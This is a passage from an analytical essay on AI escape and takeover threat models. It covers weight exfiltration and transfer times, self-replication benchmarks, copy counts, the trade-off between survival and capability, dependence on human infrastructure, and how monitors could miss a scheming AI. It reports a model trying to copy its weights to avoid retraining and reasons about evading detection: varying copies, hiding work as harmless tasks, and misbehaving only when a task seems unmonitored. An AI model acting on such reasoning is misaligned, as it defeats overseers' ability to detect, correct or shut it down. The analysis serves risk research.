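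An AI could also limit itself to improvements that don't change its goals. Using less compute to run the same weights would let it run more copies of itself without creating a rival. In Tadepalli's model, however, efficiency gains alone don't sustain an explosion, because the tasks AI still can't do eventually become a bottleneck. An AI that refused to be retrained would run into that limit unless it could already do all the research itself.

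How reassuring this is depends on the AI's goals and alternatives. An AI that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to worry about its successors. One with long-term goals may expect the company to replace it within months whatever it does, so holding back would gain it little time. The successor problem is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an AI would race ahead by itself than to doubt that a company would do so with the AI's help.

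## How fast an AI could copy itself

An AI can avoid the successor problem by copying its weights unchanged. To make a working copy outside its developers' control, it needs access to the weights, a connection to send them over, hardware that can run them, and a way to keep that hardware. Sending the file usually takes minutes or hours. Finding and keeping suitable hardware is harder, which limits how far an AI could spread.

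### Getting the weights onto another machine

People can use a company's model without having access to its weights, because the model runs on the company's servers, which send back only the answers. An agent running on that model is in much the same position. To copy itself, it would have to break into the machines that store the weights and move a very large file out before anyone stopped the transfer. Developers of open-weight models remove this obstacle by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An ability that first appears in a closed model is therefore likely to appear in a downloadable one within a year.

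A model's file size depends mainly on how many parameters, or individual numbers, the model has. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight Chinese model with 122 billion parameters that takes up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that some are believed to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes.

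The transfer time is the number of bits in the file divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a speed common in data centres, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, the speed of a decent home connection.

| Size of the file | 10 gigabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 100 megabits a second |
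|---|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes (122 billion parameters) | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 5 terabytes (5 trillion parameters) | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

These times assume that the AI has the whole connection to itself. A company can make the first transfer much slower by limiting how fast data can leave its network. With a cap of 10 megabits a second, 5 terabytes would take 46 days. The AI could shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, with some loss of quality. It could also train a smaller model to imitate it, though that model would be a successor rather than a copy.

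The weights need software to run them, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI as having replicated only if it deploys its weights, its application code and the environment they run in, without human supervision. Most of this extra software is small and free to download, so it adds little time. If the weights are public too, a new copy can download them from a public website, as some agents in Air and colleagues' tests did without prompting.

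Hardware is scarcer. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Two 80-gigabyte chips are enough for the 119-gigabyte model. A 5-terabyte model would need at least 63 of them, connected by fast links, just to hold its weights, and more memory for its working data. Air and colleagues note that only a small share of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable chips even for their much smaller models. They think the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers with security weak enough to break.

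The AI then has to keep the hardware. If it rents chips, someone has to pay the bill every month. If it steals them, the owners, who bought this expensive equipment for their own work, have good reason to investigate why that work has slowed down.

### Why a large model cannot spread like a worm

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. One of the fastest on record, SQL Slammer, infected most of the machines it could, around 75,000 of them, in about ten minutes in January 2003. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four English sentences, and fitted into a single packet. Each infected machine sent packets to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Over a 100-megabit connection, a machine could send about 30,000 copies of the worm a second. Sending one copy of a one-terabyte AI model over the same connection would take 22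 hours.

Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. If every copy of an AI took an hour to produce another, and always had a suitable machine available, the AI would reach 75,000 machines in about 16 hours. At 22 hours per copy, it would take about 15 days. Suitable machines would run out long before the AI reached that number. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in common database software and needed almost no memory, so any computer with the flaw could run it. An AI model, by contrast, might break into an ordinary office server that can't run it.

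Instructions for an AI can spread faster than the AI itself. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of a prompt that passed itself from one AI-powered application to another. A prompt can spread quickly because it is a short text and the applications it infects already have a model running. But it relies on the abilities of somebody else's model, and the company that runs that model can cut it off.

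Slammer had only one way into a machine, and the right patch blocked it. An AI agent can look for another way in. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with only 9 billion parameters set up a working model on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. No single patch would stop such an agent, though it would spread far more slowly than Slammer did.

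### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI introduced in 2025, breaks self-replication into 20 kinds of task, which cover obtaining weights and compute, installing a copy on that compute and keeping the copy running. On 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and compute, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access.

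AISI simplified the tasks and thought that models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It also scored each task separately, which overstates how likely models are to complete the whole process. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, likewise found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication. Models had trouble retaining necessary information and making decisions when several of them worked together.

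Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in 2026. They instructed an agent to break into another computer and set up a working model there, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs and the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B in 33 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But the Claude models copied Qwen's weights, because they had no access to their own. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. The larger Qwen model refused 62 per cent of the time, and if refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to 7 per cent.

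The researchers also let copies make further copies. Starting from a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Across all the tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Over a fast connection, transferring the files takes only a small part of that time.

The scores show what an AI can do once it has found a badly defended computer with the right hardware. Air and colleagues built each target computer with suitable chips, one easy weakness and none of the usual defences, and they told the agent where to look. The test therefore left out finding such computers, which they consider the hardest step. Such computers exist, but nobody has measured how many an AI could find.

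Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, studied much cheaper hardware. According to Nolan, the company's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about 55 dollars each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. In a separate trial, the researchers started an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated such devices and instructed it to spread to the others. A worm using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five attempts. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the whole sequence.

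Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs were told to spread, and the target machines required no password. This is a fair objection to treating the trial as evidence about break-ins, but it matters less for the copying itself, which was easier to study without security barriers. A bigger gap in the evidence is that GLM-5.2, the model that succeeded, is larger than the models that might fit on household devices, and none of the smaller ones succeeded. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, they expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. At three days per doubling, going from one device to a million would take two months.

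In most of these tests, people told the AI to copy itself. A rogue AI would have to do it on its own initiative, and the evidence on that is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. Researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test closer to ordinary work, in which an agent must keep a service running while an automatic process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. The researchers watch whether the agent copies itself to cope.

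Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their safety policies on autonomous replication as AI systems have become better at it. Anthropic's policy originally treated the ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for stricter safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

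### How many copies there could be

An AI inside a large AI company could multiply without transferring anything, because its weights are already in the memory of thousands of chips, and each set of chips can work on many tasks at once. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers one company's chips could replace if AI reached the level of a top human expert. They count in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 on a task that takes a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

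Chan and colleagues give a range equivalent to 2 million to 200 million researchers, because the number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower. They also assume that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models. If it needed a hundred times as much, the central estimate would drop to 200,000, still far more researchers than any company employs. A rogue AI could use this workforce only if it controlled the company's chips, which the company also needs to serve its customers.

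Outside the company, an AI has to earn or steal what it uses. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct danger. Such agents can use money to rent more chips and run more copies of themselves, which can then earn more money. At the time no AI could carry out the whole process. By May 2026, Air and colleagues could price the hardware at 1 to 2 dollars an hour for the chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B and 5 to 8 dollars an hour for the two chips that run the 122-billion-parameter model.

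At those prices, a million dollars a month would pay for about 170 to 270 copies of the larger Qwen model. A model with 5 trillion parameters, running on 63 chips of the same kind, would cost roughly 160 to 250 dollars an hour, so the same million would run only five to eight copies. Each copy could work on several tasks at once, so the number of workers would be somewhat higher, but still far below the millions that Chan and colleagues calculate for a single company.

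Small models can also cover their running costs more easily. A copy that costs 2 dollars an hour to run can cover that with work that pays less than the minimum wage in most rich countries. A leading model has to earn thousands of dollars a day to keep running, and large payments to cloud companies are easier to trace.

An AI that steals its hardware doesn't have these costs. Its growth then depends on how many further copies an average copy makes before it loses its machine. The population grows if this number, which works like *k* in Fermi's reactor, is above 1. On the third machine in a chain, the larger Qwen model succeeded in about 6 per cent of attempts, so it would need about 17 attempts for each new copy. If each attempt takes an hour, a new copy would take less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would leave time for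 about 14 new copies. Low success rates alone would therefore not prevent growth, but a shortage of machines with good chips and bad security would, and the shortage gets worse as the copies use them up.

### Spreading out or staying capable

An AI that has scattered copies of itself is hard to remove because people have to find every copy. If investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of ten copies survives. With a hundred copies, that rises to 63 per cent, and with a thousand, survival is almost certain. These figures assume that each copy is found independently, but the copies run the same weights, use similar software and may have entered through the same weakness, so whatever reveals one could expose many others. An AI can reduce that risk by setting up its copies differently. In Palisade's tests, the copies' setups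 varied without any instruction to vary them.

The surviving copies would be weak, however, because small devices can run only small models, or large ones very slowly. When a model is split across several machines, each new token has to pass through all of them in turn. If 15 machines in different homes each added a delay of 30 milliseconds, a token would take almost half a second. The 500,000 tokens of one researcher's day would then take about two and a half days, even if the chips worked instantly. The AI could process several texts in parallel to do more work overall, but this would not speed up any single line of thought.

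Slow connections would hinder self-improvement more than everyday work. In the usual method of training, the chips exchange a set of corrections about as large as the model after every step, and training takes many thousands of steps. Over home connections, each exchange for a one-terabyte model would take most of a day. Researchers have found ways to reduce the delay by exchanging corrections less often, but a network of stolen computers would still be a poor place to train a leading model. Running more copies doesn't make up for this. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a perfect copy does not evolve. For an AI's descendants to differ from it, the program that copies the weights would have to change them, and most random changes to a working program do harm.

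Copies can learn a little without any change to their weights. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and the success rate for setting up a working model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Such notes can record what works on a particular device, but they are unlikely to make a small model capable of outwitting a government.

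An escaped AI therefore has to choose between being hard to remove and being powerful. If it stays in one large data centre, it has the compute to improve itself, but people can locate it and the owner can cut its power. If it spreads over thousands of small machines, it may survive for years, but the company it escaped from can build something much stronger in that time. An AI that needed less hardware would face less of a trade-off. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test although it runs on a single chip, and it is small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card. If a model that fits on one such card could do the work of a top researcher, an AI would give up much less capability by scattering, and people would have to search millions of homes for it.

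The AI could also run in a data centre and keep most of its copies switched off elsewhere as insurance. An inactive copy needs storage but no special chips, and 5 terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive. Cutting the power or even shutting down the internet would stop the AI from copying itself, but would not erase the stored files. But a stored file can do nothing until a person or program loads it onto suitable hardware. After a shutdown, the people who control the large data centres could therefore keep the most capable models from running again, even if they never found all the copies.

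## Thinking speed and dependence on the physical world

An AI that stays in a large data centre keeps the compute that lets it think faster than the people trying to control it. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter imagined a mind running a million times faster than a brain. Today's models outpace people by a far smaller factor, and they often have to wait for things that faster thinking can't speed up, such as a delivery or an email reply. They also run on machines that people repair and supply with electricity, so an AI that got rid of those people too early would soon stop running.

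Speed of thought is how quickly one copy of an AI works through a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. It differs from parallel work, in which many copies do separate things at once, and from quality of thought, which is how good the results are. Nielsen expects superintelligence to have all of these advantages, since anyone who can build one such mind can run a million, each a thousand times faster. But one advantage doesn't always make up for the lack of another. Running a million copies at once speeds up guessing a password, but not writing a proof in which every line depends on the one before. A weak chess player given fifty times as long for each move will play better, but may still lose to a grandmaster.

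### How fast current models are

A model writes one token at a time, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, and read silently at about 240 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured two leading models released in September 2026. OpenAI's model wrote 45 to 49 tokens a second, according to the firm's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's wrote about 62, according to its *Claude Fable 5.1*. A large Chinese open-weight model wrote 78, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

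Some services are much faster. OpenAI announced in *Ultrafast mode preview* that it could run the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, reached 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips.

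| Model | Tokens a second | Multiple of human speech | Multiple of silent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | 14 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 19 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 290 | 180 |

These ratios compare words, but people do much of their thinking without words, so finished work is a better basis for comparison. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as up to eight hours of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 would need 2.2 hours to write that many tokens, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast as the person. At 750 tokens a second, the same work would take 11 minutes, about 43 times as fast. The token count is uncertain by a factor of ten, so these ratios are too.

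Fifty times human speed is therefore a plausible round estimate for the fastest hardware available now. If a government takes 24 hours to reach a decision, an AI running at that speed can do 50 days' worth of human thinking in that time. It could work out a response to every option the ministers are considering. But it would have only one day's news to think about, because events don't speed up with it. It would have to wait to find out how the ministers vote, and it would have to try a stolen password to find out whether it still works.

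Extra thinking also brings smaller and smaller improvements. Developers let users choose how long a model thinks, and Artificial Analysis scores models at different settings on a mixture of professional, scientific and coding tasks. At its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra took 3.1 minutes per task and scored 43. It scored 55 at 8 minutes and only 57 at 19.2 minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 at its second-highest setting and 49 at its highest. An AI with 50 days to think may find a better plan than it would in a day, but it won't find one 50 times as good.

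Taking over more ordinary AI chips would mainly let an AI run more copies of itself, because adding chips speeds up each copy only up to a point. On these chips, most of the memory is separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, and the weights have to move from one to the other for every token. Cerebras (2026) explains that spreading a model over more chips reduces the time this takes but adds time for the chips to coordinate, until adding more makes the model slower. The company avoids much of the problem by making one chip out of an entire silicon wafer, with memory beside each of its 900,000 processing cores.

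Few customers have access to the fastest service, so an escaped AI would probably lose most of this speed. It would write perhaps 50 tokens a second on ordinary rented or stolen chips. If it were split across 15 household machines, as in the example of the scattered AI, it would write about two tokens a second, which is slower than a person talks.

### Amdahl's law

Hard-to-automate tasks limit how much AI can speed up research, and the same limit applies to any job in which one part doesn't get faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described it in 1967. If *p* is the share of the original time that speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it becomes, then

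overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, of which 90 are spent thinking and 10 waiting for other people. An AI that thinks 50 times faster does the thinking in 1.8 hours but still waits 10 hours. It finishes in 11.8 hours, about 8.5 times as fast as the person, and spends 85 per cent of that time waiting.

| Share of the job that speeds up | Overall gain at 50× | Overall gain at 1,000× | Gain with instant thought |
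|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 48 | 500 | 1,000 |

If waiting takes up a tenth of a job, raising an AI's thinking speed from 50× to 1,000× hardly helps. Cutting the waiting from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while keeping thinking speed at 50× makes the AI four times as fast overall.

Cerebras's own tests show this effect. The same model wrote up to 14 times faster on the company's chips than on the standard service, but it finished a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times faster, and hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. If the full factor of 14 applied to all token writing, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12 per cent of the original time on the professional tasks, and 8 per cent on the exam questions, was spent on something other than writing tokens. In that case, even infinitely fast chips would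 have made the professional tasks less than nine times faster.

Amdahl's law weakens the argument from speed, but much of the argument still holds. In the invented example at the start, the AI needed 30 days to spread too widely to be contained, and even well-prepared people needed 29 to stop it. Suppose that the AI spent 27 of its days thinking at human speed and 3 waiting. If it thought 50 times as fast, it would finish in about three and a half days. If it spent 3 days thinking and 27 waiting, the same speedup would still leave it needing about 27 days, and the people would lose by only about two. A bank that holds large transfers overnight, or a cloud company that checks new customers before renting them chips, adds to the part of the plan that the AI can't speed up.

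But the law describes a single job of fixed size. An AI with many copies could pursue a thousand plans and work on some while others wait. It could also prefer plans with few slow steps, such as breaking into computers rather than building or growing something. Chan and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to keep pace with each other in cyberspace, since both can use AI, but worry more about biology. Defenders against a virus would face most of the slow steps, because the virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

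### Eleven days instead of a year

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026, one engineer, Sumner, supervised copies of Anthropic's Claude as they translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which makes the AI-assisted rewrite about 33 times as fast. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in reporting a large speedup, but his estimate isn't obviously too high. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, hand rewrites planned for nine months tend to take 18 or more, because programmers keep adding features to the old version in the meantime.

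Most of the speed came from parallel work. About 64 copies of Claude ran at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. Together they wrote 690 million tokens over the 11 days, an average of about 11 tokens a second per copy. That is less than a fifth of the speed Artificial Analysis later measured for Claude Fable 5.1. The copies evidently spent much of the time reading, waiting for other programs, or idle.

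According to Sumner's log, the copies saved nearly 800,000 lines of code on the first full day, none of which worked. Getting it to work took the other ten days, starting with about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling. The next step was a test suite of about 60,000 tests, a few of which take more than a minute each. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and a single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes. Early on, copies undid one another's work, and Sumner had to rewrite their instructions.

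Some steps stayed at human pace. Before coding began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the trickier patterns, and he then spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the process. He merged the new code on 14 May, but it first reached users of a finished product, Anthropic's Claude Code, on 17 June, 45 days after the start. Measured to that date, the speed-up was about eightfold instead of 33-fold. This comparison is a little unfair, because a handwritten version would also have needed testing before release. Sumner's promised account of the rewrite also took longer to appear than the rewrite itself had taken (Willison, 2026). As of 8 July, the new code had not yet appeared in a stable release of Bun itself.

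Sumner also saved time by skipping some human review. He read a lot of the code himself, but with a million new lines he relied on the tests and mainly checked that the AI copies reviewing the code were catching mistakes. That was reasonable for Bun, which had an unusually thorough set of tests that didn't depend on the programming language. Few plans for escaping human control could be tested with anything like Bun's million automatic checks. But the case shows how people under time pressure come to trust one AI's review of another's work, which would help an AI that wanted to slip something past them.

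Other kinds of work have gained less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation the company ran on a test of operating a computer through its screen, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* says the company expects its faster service to allow several rounds within a working day. That would be a large gain, but each round would still end with a person reading the results.

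Making physical objects is slower still. Nielsen mentions AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that takes hours to produce chip layouts that used to take people weeks or months. A factory then needs months to make the chip. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems generally superior to humans might not speed up technological development very much, because it takes time to run experiments and set up supplies of specialised materials.

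### How long an AI would run without people

How long a data centre would keep working without people depends on which people are missing. If only its own staff stayed at home, most of it would probably run for weeks or months. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, a site with 100,000 would lose about 14 a day and still have 95,000 working after a year. Software can move ordinary work away from failed chips, although a large training run usually has to stop and restart from its last saved state. A burst pipe or a failed pump is more serious, because chips shut themselves down within minutes if they overheat.

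If the people who run the electricity grid stayed away as well, the data centre would have much less time. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and when a safety system shuts a station down, staff usually have to find the fault before they restart it. A reasonable guess is that an unattended national grid would last between a few days and two weeks, though nobody has tested this. Backup generators at a data centre typically have fuel for another day or two.

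Robots could replace the missing workers only if they could do a very wide range of jobs. In the data centre, they would have to swap parts in racks designed for human hands and fix the cooling. Outside it, they would have to deliver fuel, repair power lines and replace transformers that weigh many tonnes. Over the years, they would also need new chips and new robots, which would require mines, refineries and chip factories.

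A robot's body may be easier to build than the software that controls it. Students have built cheap robots that can cook a simple meal when a person steers them remotely, and a capable AI could take over the steering. A robotics paper from RAND, an American research institute that advises on national security, warns that millions of robots may one day be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". So an AI might not need to build its first workforce. But most of today's robots do one narrow job, such as welding car doors or vacuuming floors, and couldn't do other work such as repairing an electrical transformer.

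### The RAND study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another RAND study, examines what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and that they counted only the death of every human as extinction.

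The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even with all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and too widely scattered, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The researchers found pandemics harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, though communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them some other way. The third scenario, deliberately heating the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, met their standard for a true extinction threat. It would require making the gases in secret on an industrial scale, and they were unsure what AI would contribute.

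Vermeer and colleagues conclude that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any one of them:

- the aim of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get help and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating once no people are left to maintain it.

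An AI that depends on human workers lacks the last of these. In a scenario where drones spread a disease, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to researchers quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The AI would stop working before it could hunt down the survivors.

An indifferent AI could still meet the first requirement, because it could pursue extinction as a means to something else, such as stopping people from building a rival. The study also sets a much higher bar than the argument about outpacing the human response, which requires only a permanent loss of control. Vermeer and colleagues think it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

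### Whether dependence protects people

Critics of the takeover argument can raise a strong objection based on the AI's dependence on human workers. An AI that attacked the people who maintain it would destroy its own power supply. If it instead seized control and made demands, the workers could refuse to keep it running. Until robots can run the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, the objection goes, an attack would defeat itself however fast the AI could think.

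The objection works well against an early, open attack, but workers have less power than it suggests. An AI shares its power supply with hospitals and homes, so power station staff may have to cut those off too unless they know exactly where it is running. Workers also have to know that the AI exists, and technicians who replace chips in a data centre can't tell whether those chips are serving a paying customer or a rogue AI. Dictators also depend on millions of workers and soldiers, yet they often keep power for decades because each person who refuses to cooperate takes a risk, and one refusal changes little.

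An AI could avoid the problem by waiting. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replies to RAND that an AI has no need to hurry once people have lost control, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That is true, but until it is in control it has good reason to hurry, because its developers may replace it with a newer model within months or notice what it is doing. An AI that waits for robots to take over the economy also gives up most of the benefit of thinking quickly, because its plan would take years and people could respond in that time if they noticed.

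An AI could also get people to do physical work for it. Most employees already take instructions by email, and many have never met the sender. An AI with money could hire contractors, bribe officials, or set up a company whose staff believe they work for an ordinary employer. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI in control could give a small group a false reason to make weapons, or order part of the population to kill the rest. It points out that past genocides needed little technology.

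Human helpers, though, bring back the slow steps that limit overall speed under Amdahl's law, and any of them might expose the plan. If each of a hundred helpers has a 1 per cent chance of reporting something suspicious, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will, and one informant is enough. The AI can reduce this risk by splitting the work into jobs that look harmless, such as installing cooling for what appears to be a normal data centre.

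The boldest reply is that an AI could survive the collapse of civilisation and rebuild from a small base. In this scenario, everyone has died and one AI, as capable as a brilliant human engineer, is running on a single chip with solar power and two remote-controlled robots. It doesn't need the grid, because its solar panels last for decades. Abandoned houses and data centres contain millions of spare chips. Each chip the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI, and the robots can build more robots from scrap. Restoring the chip industry might take much longer, but the AI wouldn't need today's industry, which competition has optimised for cost. It could use slower, simpler machines that draw circuits with an electron beam, and build huge numbers of them to make up for their low speed.

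The minimum size of the base depends mostly on how much hardware the AI needs. A data-centre chip, with its share of the computer and cooling, uses about a kilowatt. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so one chip needs about 14 panels, as well as batteries for the night. Those panels would cover about the area of a house's roof, and two robots could manage them. A model of 5 trillion parameters, which needs at least 63 chips, would require about 900 panels. The reply is therefore much stronger for an AI efficient enough to do brilliant work on one chip than for today's leading models.

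Even then, the rebuilding would be slow. If the robots doubled their number once a year, two robots would take 19 years to become a million. An AI could wait that long if no people were left to oppose it, but hostile people could smash the robots long before there were enough of them to matter. The reply shows that an AI might outlive humanity with very little equipment, but not how it would defeat humanity first. While people are alive and organised, the AI still needs their power stations or their cooperation.

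People may also lose this protection without any plot by an AI, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate warehouses, power stations and eventually data centre maintenance. Each step removes some of the workers whose refusal to work would matter. A patient AI would gain more from a data centre and power supply that could run for a year without staff than from chips that let it think ten times faster.

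## Whether anyone would notice in time

An AI that waits years for robots to replace its human workers succeeds only if nobody works out what it is doing. The slower the AI, the more the argument depends on the fifth premise, that people miss or misunderstand the AI's early steps. For decades, writers could only imagine how this might happen. But in 2026, AI agents at several organisations did things that nobody had asked for, and investigators later reconstructed who had seen what and when.

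### Three kinds of noticing

People can notice an escaping AI in three senses. They can see that something is odd, such as a server sending out data at three in the morning. They can recognise that an AI is responsible, rather than a criminal, a bug or a careless colleague. And they can realise that it is an emergency, serious enough to justify waking the chief executive and stopping profitable work.

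For the argument to work, only one of these has to come late. In the inequality, *T*(detect) ends when someone notices the oddity, and *T*(attribute) ends when someone recognises the AI. *T*(decide) then lasts as long as people think they have an ordinary problem. These periods add up, so a company that spots strange traffic in a minute and identifies the AI in an hour can still respond too late if its managers spend two months treating the episode as a messy experiment.

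Whether anyone notices in time also depends on who is looking. Staff who run AI agents all day know at once that an AI is responsible, but may dismiss what they see because their agents often do odd things. The victim of a break-in recognizes the emergency but may not know whose AI is responsible. The victim can secure its own systems but has no way to shut down the AI.

### How people could miss the early signs

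AI companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. An internal research prototype carried out most of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, only a small number of its staff used that model. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full hacking ability. It says that the guardrails in its public products would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. So the prototype ran with weaker automatic supervision than those products, and nobody outside the company could monitor it.

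Agents also produce far more text than people can read. When Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its own models had reached the internet during tests, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 400 years of full-time work. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, and Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. This kind of checking is probably unavoidable, but it is least reliable when the model has bad goals, because it might not report another copy of itself.

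An AI might also behave well on purpose, as in the covert preparation phase of Bostrom's scenario, until it stops pretending and acts against its developers. Bostrom calls this moment the "treacherous turn". A cleverer AI is better at guessing what its developers want to see, so its safety record may improve as it becomes more dangerous. Each test it passes then makes people more willing to trust it with greater responsibility.

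Such an AI has to tell tests from real work, and recent models often suspect they are being tested. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier Anthropic model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts, and more often in tests of whether it would resist shutdown. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The study behind that warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that some of them are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the study found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might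 be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A treacherous AI needs a reliable sign that nobody is testing it. A model can consider that a task might be a test without believing that it is one, and if it suspects every task, it learns little from its suspicions. Suppose half of a model's tasks are tests, and it suspects 96 per cent of those. If it also suspects 5 per cent of its real tasks, then a task that arouses no suspicion has a 96 per cent chance of being real, and the model could misbehave fairly safely. If it suspects 90 per cent of its real tasks, the chance falls to 71 per cent and misbehaving is riskier. AISI's figure covers only tests, so we can't use it to work out which case is closer to the truth.

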